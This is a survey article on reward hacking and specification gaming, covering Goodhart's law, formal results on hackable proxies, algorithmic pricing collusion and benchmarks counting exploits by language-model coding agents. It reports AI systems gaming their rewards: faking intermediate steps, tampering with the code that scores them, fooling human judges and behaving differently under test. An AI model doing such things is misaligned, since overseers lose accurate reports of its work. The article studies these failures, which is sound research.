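# Reward Hacking of Institutional Rules by Learning Agents, and Pricing Collusion That Nobody Programmed

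## Measures, mechanisms and agents that learn

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when a computer program scores well on the objective its designers wrote down but defeats the purpose of that objective. The name comes from machine learning, but economists, psychologists and anthropologists had described very similar behaviour in banks, schools and police forces decades earlier. A related problem arises when programs with different owners learn under shared rules, such as those of an auction or a market, and arrive at an outcome that the rules exist to prevent.

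In an example of reward hacking from 2016, a program that OpenAI researchers trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, learned to loop through three targets for points instead of finishing the race. In research on pricing collusion, economists have let pricing programs compete in simulated markets with no instruction except to maximize profit. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), a survey of these experiments, reports that prices can still settle above the competitive level.

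Both kinds of program scored well on the measure they were trained to maximize. But the boat's trainers got a boat that does not race, while a shopkeeper who owned one of the pricing programs would have been very happy with it.

### The terms, and a market with two kiosks

A *reward* is a number, such as points for hitting a target, that a program receives after it acts and tries to maximise over time. A *learning agent* is a program that changes its behaviour in response to the rewards it has received, or to a record of past outcomes that someone shows it. A program that charges 2 euros for coffee one day and 3 the next, then gradually moves towards whichever price earned more, is a learning agent, while a till that always charges 2 euros is not.

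Designers can seldom express their goal as a number, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an exam. Marks normally go together with knowledge of the subject, but a student with a strong enough reason to do well may also cheat, which raises the mark without adding knowledge. They think it is often more accurate to treat an agent's reward as a proxy for the objective than as its definition.

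With several players there has to be some rule for combining what they do. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns the actions of several players into outcomes and payments. In a sealed-bid auction, for instance, the bidders hand in envelopes, and the highest bidder gets the painting and pays what she wrote. Tax schedules and online marketplaces are mechanisms too. What a player should do in one usually depends on what the others do, and this is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose two neighbouring kiosks sell the same coffee, which costs each of them 1 euro a cup, and each may charge 2 euros or 3. Their daily profits in euros, kiosk A's first, are:

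| | B charges 2 | B charges 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 2** | 50 and 50 | 90 and 20 |
| **A charges 3** | 20 and 90 | 80 and 80 |

A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B charges 3, A's best response is to charge 2, which attracts most of the customers and earns A 90 euros instead of 80. If B charges 2, A's best response is still to charge 2. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Here, both kiosks charge 2 in equilibrium. Neither can earn more by changing its price alone, though both would earn more if they both charged 3.

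The kiosks are a toy version of Bertrand competition, a model in which firms compete by setting prices and each firm's profit is the quantity it sells times the gap between its price and its unit cost. Bichler and colleagues explain that the equilibrium price equals unit cost when the goods are identical, the firms have the same costs and every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. When the goods differ a little, the equilibrium price is somewhat above cost but below what a monopolist would charge. Researchers who study pricing algorithms use the equilibrium price of the game played once as their benchmark. This is the *competitive price*, and any higher price is *supracompetitive*.

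Real kiosks open every morning, so their owners play this game repeatedly, not once. If each kiosk charges 3 for as long as the other does, and switches to 2 for good after any cut, then cutting the price earns A an extra 10 euros today but costs it 30 euros on every day that follows. An owner who cares about next week will leave the price alone, so this pair of strategies is also a Nash equilibrium, of the repeated game. Prices can therefore stay high even when each player is doing the best it can. Economists who use the word *collusion* strictly mean this kind of arrangement, in which a scheme that rewards compliance and punishes price cuts keeps prices high.

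### Older observations, in their own settings

The best-known statement about proxies began as a joke about the British money supply. Charles Goodhart, who was an economist at the Bank of England, tells the story in a memoir, *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997). Around 1970 he helped to estimate an equation linking the money supply to incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping its direct controls on credit, because if the equation held, interest rates would be enough to keep money in check. The controls ended in 1971. Banks then competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. Within a couple of years the equation for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, had broken down, though the one for narrow money still held. In *Problems of Monetary Management*,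 Goodhart (1984) calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

Other countries' equations were failing too, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the aggregate that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He put this in what he calls a jocular footnote for a conference in Australia in 1975. In the version that Karwowski and colleagues quote, an observed statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The British episode is ambiguous evidence, because critics blamed loose monetary policy for the breakdown and Goodhart claims only that the change of regime explains a large part of it. The pattern across countries is more interesting, though he offers it only as an observation.

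Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, made a more pessimistic argument in the mid-1970s. The more a society relies on a number for its decisions, he argued, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. This goes further than Goodhart, because Campbell expected damage to the work as well as to the statistics. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal, but his examples are persuasive. Some American cities judged their police by the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many such burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. In Texarkana, private contractors whose fees depended on disadvantaged children's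 gains in test scores taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. When this came out, the contractors replied, with some justification under the letter of the agreement, that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that one test.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the trouble can arise without any corruption. Governments forecast the effects of their policies using statistical models whose equations described how people had behaved in the past. People choose their behaviour in light of the policy in force, so a new policy changes the equations themselves; Marcellino and Salmon quote the passage in which he sets this out as a chain of deductions. Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, makes the same argument with American football. A team has four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball far enough to keep it. In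 his example, the Houston Oilers kick the ball away on nearly every fourth down in their own end of the field, and a forecaster who knows nothing about football could predict that they will do so again next week. If the league then allowed six downs, the forecast would immediately fail, because the kick was a sensible response to the four-down rule rather than a fixed habit. Firms likewise change their investment when a government changes how it sets taxes, because what they invest today depends on the taxes they expect later.

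The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now know as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), which is about the spread of audit through British universities. Her next sentence, as quoted in the blog post *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, observes that the more people come to expect examination performance, the worse it discriminates between individuals. This can happen without any cheating. If every student drills for the exam, they may all do well, and an examiner can no longer learn much from the marks about who is better. A year before Strathern, Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, had written that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and he was already calling it Goodhart's law.

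### Whose purpose fails

In the boat example, the same researchers chose points as the reward, wanted a boat that races, and bore the loss when they did not get one. This is the ordinary form of reward hacking, in which the agent fails the person who wrote its reward.

A seller who tells a program to maximize profit is in a different position, because profit is more or less what he wants. He may also want to keep his customers loyal and avoid trouble with regulators, but those are side conditions. If the two kiosks' programs settle at 3 euros, each owner makes 30 euros a day more than at the competitive price and has no reason to object. The customers are worse off. Of the hundred who would have bought a coffee at 2 euros, eighty now pay an extra euro and twenty go without.

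The pricing case therefore has a second designer, whoever wrote the rules of the market. This may be a legislature and a competition authority, or the company that runs an online marketplace. They leave sellers free to pursue profit because they expect competition to push prices down. When competition stops doing that, the rules no longer serve their purpose, even though the sellers may not have broken any of them. Prices that programs learn to keep high without communicating are lawful in most jurisdictions, according to Bichler and colleagues.

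There is good reason, then, to hesitate before calling this reward hacking. Karwowski and colleagues measure a proxy's failure by comparing the proxy reward on which the agent trains with the true reward that its designer cares about, and they look for a point at which the first keeps rising while the second falls. For the kiosk owner the two rewards are the same, so one cannot rise while the other falls. They can diverge only if the true reward is taken to be somebody else's, such as that of the coffee drinkers or of society at large, which nobody asked the program to serve. The economists' term, *algorithmic collusion*, avoids this difficulty. Bichler and colleagues define it as learning algorithms setting prices above the one-shot equilibrium without anyone having programmed them to, so the term applies whether or not the owner is pleased.

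Pricing collusion can be treated alongside reward hacking because it has the same structure one level up, in the market. A market economy lets profit guide sellers because, under competition, they are expected to earn it by serving buyers well and at low prices. Profit is then a proxy for serving buyers, and a program that raises profit without serving anyone better has exploited the gap between the proxy and its purpose. This is an analogy, and it stretches the usual meaning of "designer", since nobody specified a market the way a programmer specifies a reward. Still, it fits the older examples surprisingly well. The Texarkana contractors also gave their owners what they wanted, at the expense of the people who had drawn up the terms. In this respect, Campbell's cases are closer to the kiosks than to the boat.

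Researchers who see their boat going round in circles will quickly rewrite its reward. But a seller who notices that his pricing program has settled on a profitable price has no reason to change it, and neither does his competitor. Someone else has to fix the problem, and they may not have access to the programs or even know that the price is too high.

### Finding a loophole without looking for one

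The people in the older cases mostly knew what they were doing. A contractor who teaches the answers to a test knows it, and so does a borrower who deposits his loan back into the banking system. A learning agent can arrive at the same kind of behavior without being aware of it.

A simple pricing program for kiosk A could keep a running estimate of the daily profit from each of two prices. On most days it charges the price with the higher estimate, but it occasionally tries the other to see whether conditions have changed, which is called *exploration*. Each evening it uses the day's takings to update the estimate for the price it charged. It contains no model of kiosk B, customers or competition law. Bichler and colleagues think that sellers on large platforms have similarly limited information, since they see the profit from the price they set but know little or nothing about demand or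 their rivals' strategies. But they cite work by Xavier Lambin showing that high prices can arise even among programs about this simple, which have no memory of earlier prices and so cannot react to them.

A procedure like this finds loopholes because it keeps whatever raised its score. If a route the designer foresaw and one he overlooked score the same, nothing in the procedure favours the first. If the overlooked route scores higher, the procedure will favour it once it has tried it often enough. It can do this without intending to exploit the rule or understanding it, though understanding may well help. Some recent language models, trained heavily by trial and error, do reason about how a task is scored before they go around it.

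Learning also makes the outcome harder to predict when there is more than one learner. Kiosk A's estimate for a price of 3 euros may date from days when B was charging 2, and by the time A has corrected it, B's program has changed too. The standard theory of trial-and-error learning assumes either that payoffs come from a fixed random source or that an adversary may choose them. A rival that is learning to maximize its own profit fits neither description. Bichler and colleagues say that no comprehensive theory yet predicts when such programs will reach an equilibrium and when their prices will cycle, wander or stay high. Mathematicians have made more progress on the easier case of a single agent facing a fixed reward.

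## Why a measure fails when an agent optimizes it

Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two tasks. If it spends *a* hours on the first and *b* on the second, its work is worth √*a* + √*b*, so the first hour on a task adds more than the tenth. Its employer can measure only the first task and uses √*a* as a proxy for the total value, rewarding the agent accordingly. When the agent splits its time evenly, the proxy is 2.24 and the true value is 4.47. An agent that maximizes the proxy will spend all 10 hours on the first task, which raises the proxy to 3.16 but lowers the true value to 3.16.

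Up to a point, pursuing the reward raises the true value. An agent that began by spending all its time on the second task would also produce a true value of 3.16, and each hour it moved to the first task would raise that value until the split was even. After that, the true value falls slowly at first. It is still 4 with 9 hours on the first task, but moving the tenth hour lowers it by nearly twice as much as the previous four hours combined.

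This is a simplified version of a model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure some much better than others. They concluded that a flat wage is sometimes best, because a strong reward for the measured task pulls effort away from the rest. For instance, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may stop encouraging curiosity.

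Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that if a proxy leaves out some of what matters, maximizing it can reduce the true value without limit, provided that each further unit of a good thing is worth less than the last and takes more resources to get. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) summarizes this result. In the 10-hour example, the loss is limited because √b cannot fall below zero. If the value of each task were instead the logarithm of the hours spent on it, an agent could do unlimited damage by cutting the last minutes from the second task.

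### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Neglect of an unmeasured task is only one way a proxy can fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and so selects or brings about states of the world where the metric is high.

| Variant | What goes wrong | A case |
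|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high metric also selects for error in the metric | A basketball coach who picks players by height alone misses better, shorter ones |
| Extremal | The metric tracked the goal in the range people had observed, but not beyond it | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows |
| Causal | The regulator's own intervention breaks the link between metric and goal | A teacher changes the marks, and nobody learns any more |
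| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the metric | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in. The cobra story is set in colonial India, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it "supposed".

Regressional failure is unavoidable with any inexact metric, but it is usually mild, since the tall players are still better than average. Extremal failure is harder to predict. An employer who had only seen workers spend less than five hours on the first task would have found that total value always rose with time spent on it, and would have had no warning of what happens at nine hours. Causal failure can occur even when a regulator understands the existing relationships perfectly well. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a builder uses an accurate map of wind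 speeds to site windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify cases where several agents adapt to the same rule as adversarial, and divide them into two kinds. In the first, the agents already have their own goals and exploit the regulator's choice of metric, as Campbell's police departments did. In the second, called cobra cases, the regulator creates the motive by paying agents according to the metric. In both kinds, the agents cause harm through the other three mechanisms, so one episode can belong to several variants at once. This also applies when applicants change their behaviour to suit a scoring rule, a problem computer scientists study as strategic classification.

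Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme fits learning programs less well than it fits people. It defines the first kind of adversarial failure by what the agent knows about the regulator's plans, but a pricing program that only tracks its own profit has no information about them. Their simple models also leave out how agents respond to one another, which is most of what happens between two kiosks. The label "adversarial" still applies to a market, but it doesn't explain how those responses produce the failure.

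### When the highest scores are mostly error

Regressional failure can be much worse than the basketball case suggests. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They ask what happens to G when a selector keeps only the options with the highest M. For most of their results, they assume that the error is independent of the goal.

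The answer depends on how common very large errors are. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed (a bell curve), huge errors are so rare that a high score remains good evidence of a good option. As the selector gets choosier, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly.

An error is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values, though rare, are far more common than under a bell curve, as in a power law. Suppose every option is truly worth between 0 and 1, and the selector keeps those that score at least 10. A worthless option needs an error of at least 10 to pass, while an option worth 1 needs only 9. Under a power law, errors above a threshold exceed it on average by a fixed proportion, which is one half if the error's density falls off as 1/x⁴. The worthless options that pass therefore have an average score of 15. Those worth 1 have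 an average error of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5, so among the options that pass, a higher score is a sign of lower value.

In this setting, as the selector becomes stricter, the average value of the chosen options rises, peaks, and then falls back to what a random choice would have given. El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from this for how selective one can safely be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which is high by the standards of social science, the selector should take no less than about the top half of the options. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and safely taking only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

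These figures depend on a goal that has an upper limit and an error that does not. If the goal is heavy-tailed too, the result depends on how the two tails compare, and a measure whose error has a sufficiently thinner tail than the goal works very well even at the extreme. In one example with a heavier-tailed error, the reversal begins only at about the best option in four million. An employer with 200 applicants could ignore that, but a training procedure that searches millions of candidate programs perhaps could not.

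El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommendation algorithm whose designer underestimates how strongly users' tastes drift towards what they have already watched. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. But the version that scored best on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a measure can correlate well with the true goal and still lead a maximizer to pick a poor option.

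Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and goal are independent, and sort the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal as the selector pushes the measure to its limit:

| Form | Outcome at the limit |
|---|---|
| None | The measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
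| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The meaning of "strong" has changed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used it for any negative correlation among the top scorers, and their bounded example, in which the goal drops back to its average, counts only as weak in the newer scheme. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, Majka and El-Mhamdi find the benign form, whatever the correlation between the two. They also construct a strong case by making large errors more likely for options of low value. In that case a thinner tail makes the goal collapse faster, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. One therefore has to know both how large the errors get and which options have the large ones.

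### Proxies that no agent could hack

Skalse and colleagues precisely defined what it means for a proxy never to mislead a designer. Their definition compares *policies*, rules that fix what an agent does in each situation. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks the first above the second and the true reward ranks the second above the first. Otherwise they are unhackable, and switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

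Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. But a proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one, so an incomplete proxy can be safe.

The proxy stops being safe once the robot may act at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and does nothing else, scores 0.5 on the proxy. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0, although its work is worth twice as much to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so ranks no policy above another, or if the two rank all policies identically.

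A change in policy can raise the proxy reward and lower the true one because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The weights are the rewards for those actions, so a different reward means different weights. If the agent can adjust the frequencies a little in every direction, some small adjustment will raise one sum and lower the other, unless both sets of weights rank policies the same way. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

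Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists when an agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the theorem, which fails if the frequencies for all the listed policies lie on a single line. The paper also shows that when an agent plans with a learned model of its surroundings, an error in the model can reverse the ranking of two policies just as a flawed reward can, and restricting the agent to a finite list gives no guarantee against this.

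The positive theorem is also of limited use, because it shows only that some safe proxy exists. The designer's own proxy may not be safe, as the robot with the attic-only reward shows. A more practical approach is to shorten the list of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a guarantee for just two policies, the one that is optimal for the repaired reward and a reference policy.

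Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if the only policy that the proxy underrates is one the agent would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. We therefore can't infer much from a pair's hackability about whether the agent will encounter a misleading comparison during training.

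### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues studied the path that training takes by representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, and a reward is a direction in that space. The further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it earns.

In two dimensions, this is like walking in a fenced field. Suppose the true reward is distance north and the proxy is distance in the direction 60 degrees east of north. A walker who heads in the proxy's direction gains half a metre of true reward for every metre she walks, until she reaches a fence running from north-west to south-east. She can still increase the proxy by following the fence south-east, but each metre now adds only about 0.26 metres to the proxy and subtracts about 0.71 metres from the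 true reward. The true reward falls even though neither reward's definition has changed and she has made no mistake in following the proxy.

Whether optimizing a proxy makes the true reward rise and then fall depends on the limits on what the agent can do in its environment and on the angle between the two rewards. If the angle is small, the true reward will fall in few environments. Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and varied the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That percentage depends on the environments they chose, so it does not estimate how often this happens in real systems. It does show that training does not always hack a proxy, even though nearly all proxies are hackable.

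The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the walker knows only that the true reward's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. Karwowski and colleagues proved that she should stop as soon as her proxy gain per metre falls below sin θ, on a scale where a metre walked in the proxy's own direction gains 1. If θ is 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87. Her gain per metre drops from 1 to 0.26 at the fence, so she stops there.

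This rule prevented the fall in every one of the paper's experiments, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses reward because it is pessimistic. At the fence, going on would still increase the true reward in most of the directions it might have, but the rule stops because going on would reduce it in some. The rule also needs a reliable value for θ. If the walker had wrongly believed that the true reward lay within 10 degrees of the proxy, her threshold would have been 0.17 and she would have carried on along the fence. The method seems best suited to cases where a fall would do serious harm and somebody can check the true reward directly, at least occasionally, to estimate the angle.

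### Whether more capable agents hack more

A stronger optimizer is better at exploiting a flawed measure, so one might expect more capable agents to serve their designers worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then varied the agents' abilities, mostly by changing the size of their neural networks. As ability increased, the true reward fell with five of the nine flawed rewards. With four of those five, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

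One of these agents controlled a car joining a motorway. Its designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then never had to brake, which raised the average speed even though the stopped car made no progress. The smaller networks' behaviour gave no warning of this. Not every flawed reward led to trouble. In one version of Riverraid, agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the larger networks generally also achieved better real game scores.

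Later work on language models has produced mixed results. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a set of visible tests and a hidden set that tested the same features in combination. Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden scores, though none closed it, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The measure does not distinguish deliberate cheating from a poorly written program that breaks when its features interact, so part of the weaker models' larger gap may be lack of skill. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that handle more than text, also reports that larger models hack less. Even with the better reward and clean training data,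 a model with 32 billion parameters still had a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), by contrast, reports more hacking in larger models. In its coding environment, the hacking rate was 0.08 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.45 to 0.50 for models from three families with 7 to 8 billion. The hacking appeared only in models that had developed a measurable grasp of how the flawed grader worked. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, shows no significant trend in the hacking rate over time across all models, although the rate fell with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more on ambiguous problems, but there were only nine of these.

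Part of the disagreement probably comes from what a perfect score requires. In SpecBench, a program that does everything the user asked for passes all the visible tests, so a model that can write one has no need to cheat. On Pan and colleagues' motorway, the car had to stop to achieve the highest average speed, so a better agent could only get closer to doing that. More capability therefore helps the designer when doing the task properly earns a perfect score, and hurts when a perfect score requires something the designer didn't want. When doing the task properly is enough, one would expect agents to cheat mainly on tasks they cannot do properly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers some support for this. Across most of the five models and the games it tested, the rate of hacking rose steadily with the difficulty of the task.

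## Cases of specification gaming, from simulated robots to language models

Most of the well-known cases of specification gaming come from video games, simulated robots and experiments in artificial evolution, where an agent can easily try thousands of odd strategies. In some cases, the score rewarded the wrong thing. In others, the score was reasonable, but the agent exploited a bug in the simulated world or fooled the person or program judging the result. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide the cases in *AI Finds A Way* along similar lines and acknowledge that the boundaries are fuzzy. The distinction mainly helps designers decide whether to rewrite the reward, fix the simulated world or find a better judge.

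### Scores that pay for the wrong thing

The trainers of the CoastRunners boat used the game's points as its reward, which was standard practice with video games. The boat found three targets in a lagoon that reappear soon after being hit, and it learned to time its turns to hit them again as they returned. It kept catching fire and ramming other boats, but still scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues point out that studying the reward alone would not have revealed the flaw, because the flaw also depended on the layout of the course. Rewarding only a win would remove the loophole, but a boat that had never won would then receive no reward to learn from.

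In 2017 Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red brick on a blue one. One of their rewards depended on the height of the red brick's underside while the arm was not touching it. The underside is raised when the brick sits on another brick, but also when it lies upside down. The arm learned to flip the red brick over, which is much easier than picking it up and placing it. A reward that also required the red brick to be above the blue one would have prevented this exploit.

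Artificial evolution has the same weakness. A program creates random designs, then repeatedly keeps those with the best scores and makes slightly altered copies of them. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims used this method to breed virtual creatures that could travel across the ground, and scored them by the horizontal speed of their centre of mass. He got tall, stiff creatures that fell over, because a tall body briefly moves sideways very fast as it falls. Sims stopped this by letting each creature collapse before he started measuring.

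The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each soldier. Its designers wanted the agents to defeat the enemy together, and rewarded them for any damage they did. Some of the enemies have shields that grow back. The agents learned to wear down a shield, wait for it to recover and attack again, which earned them more reward than killing the enemy. The designers patched this exploit, but there were others.

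### Bugs in the world

In StarCraft experiments without the extra reward for damage, the agents' results kept improving, and the researchers assumed that the agents were learning to fight. They then watched the agents and saw them running out of the area in which the simulator let them control their soldiers. Once they left, the game's built-in computer player took over, and it played quite well. This time there was little wrong with the reward, since the designers did want victories. They changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer step in.

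OpenAI researchers had to make several such repairs to a simulated game of hide-and-seek. They rewarded one team for staying out of sight and the other for finding it, and hoped the teams would invent strategies using blocks, ramps and walls. The first version of the playground had no edges, so the hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. The researchers then enclosed the playground and penalized agents for leaving it.

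After that, the agents did what the researchers had hoped for. The hiders barricaded themselves in, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. But then the seekers began to "surf". They climbed onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when its feet were off the ground. The hiders found that they could get rid of a ramp by pushing it through a corner of the playground at the right angle. Whether this counts as failure is debatable. The agents were rewarded for hiding and finding, and they did both, but they violated an unwritten expectation that boxes and walls would behave as they do in a real room.

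### Judges that are easy to fool

When a goal is hard to express as a formula, designers can ask people to judge the results. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did this with a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips, all shown from a single camera, and chose the one in which the robot came closer to succeeding. The robot trained on a reward inferred from their choices. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

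In an older case, a 2001 study of evolution by Claus Wilke and colleagues used small computer programs that copied themselves. The researchers wanted to prevent mutations that made the copying faster, so they tested each mutant in isolation and threw out any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to respond to inputs that occurred only in the test by not copying themselves until it was over. Any test that differs recognizably from normal conditions can be gamed this way.

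Agents can also game a judge that is just a few lines of code. In NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, one benchmark tests whether agents can reach a character called the Oracle, who is somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. It counts a success when the Oracle appears next to the player. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent that succeeded 40 per cent of the time, which was unprecedented, but then found that it never went down to look for the Oracle. It stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations. While the agent was hallucinating, every creature on the screen kept changing its appearance. Sooner or later a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the check passed. Checking the dungeon level as well would have caught this.

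Earlier agents had not found the NetHack trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that theirs did because it explored more effectively, helped by an extra reward based on a language model's judgments of what counts as progress in the game. A benchmark may therefore hold up for years because the agents tested on it are too limited to exploit it.

### How researchers collected the cases

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept a public list of specification gaming examples since 2018. It grew out of earlier lists and suggestions from other researchers, and had about 60 entries by 2020. That year, Joel Lehman and colleagues published *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of stories from artificial evolution that researchers had mostly shared informally until then. It includes the falling creatures and the self-copying programs.

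Lehman and Krakovna helped write its sequel, *AI Finds A Way*. It contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new accounts by the scientists involved. The others come from interviews, blog posts and published papers, and in some cases Dharna and colleagues asked the original researchers for more detail. They looked for surprises that came up during other research, and mostly left out staged tests of whether a system would misbehave. This makes the collection more convincing as a record of accidents. Some of the anecdotes describe successes rather than failures, such as an unconventional move by the Go program AlphaGo.

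Nobody can calculate from these collections how often specification gaming occurs, because researchers report a case only if they noticed it and found it surprising or funny. The collections omit training runs in which an agent did the job properly, which makes gaming look more common than it is. They also omit runs in which an agent gamed the reward and nobody noticed, which makes gaming look rarer. It is not clear which omission has the larger effect.

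The collections are better evidence that the problem isn't limited to one method. Dharna and colleagues note that an evolutionary algorithm produced a six-legged robot that moved upside down without using its feet. Years later, reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method also used to train the boat, produced a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips. The parallel is slightly weaker than it sounds, because both searches were looking for as many different ways of moving as possible, including ones in which the feet hardly touched the ground. Sims's falling creatures are a better example, because he wanted them to walk, and a reinforcement learning experiment in 2019 produced closely related tricks.

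### Counting exploits in language models

To measure how often agents exploit loopholes, researchers have to give many agents the same tasks and count every attempt. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 language models that could run commands and edit files. The tasks resembled ordinary office programming, such as cleaning up data, finding the cause of a fault in a log or making a program faster. Each had an honest solution, but also shortcuts that the designers of real evaluations often leave open by accident. The instructions did not mention monitoring. A separate program checked the record of each run and flagged it if the agent had, for example, faked an intermediate step or interfered with the code that measured its performance. When Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand, three of the flags were wrong, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit.

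The tasks came in a standard version and a harder one, which offered the same shortcuts but required more honest work. The exploit rates of eight of the models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
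| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder tasks. This fits the expectation that agents cheat mainly when they cannot easily do a task properly, and it means a clean record on easy tasks is weak evidence about hard ones. When Thaman chained several steps together, exploits became much more common at five steps, and the fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check.

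The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table describes an older generation. Its smallest figures also deserve some caution. Thaman reports rates of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 in each of four families of tasks, but the sample described is so small that a single exploit would be more than 1 per cent of the runs in a family. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the difference between the top and the bottom of the table.

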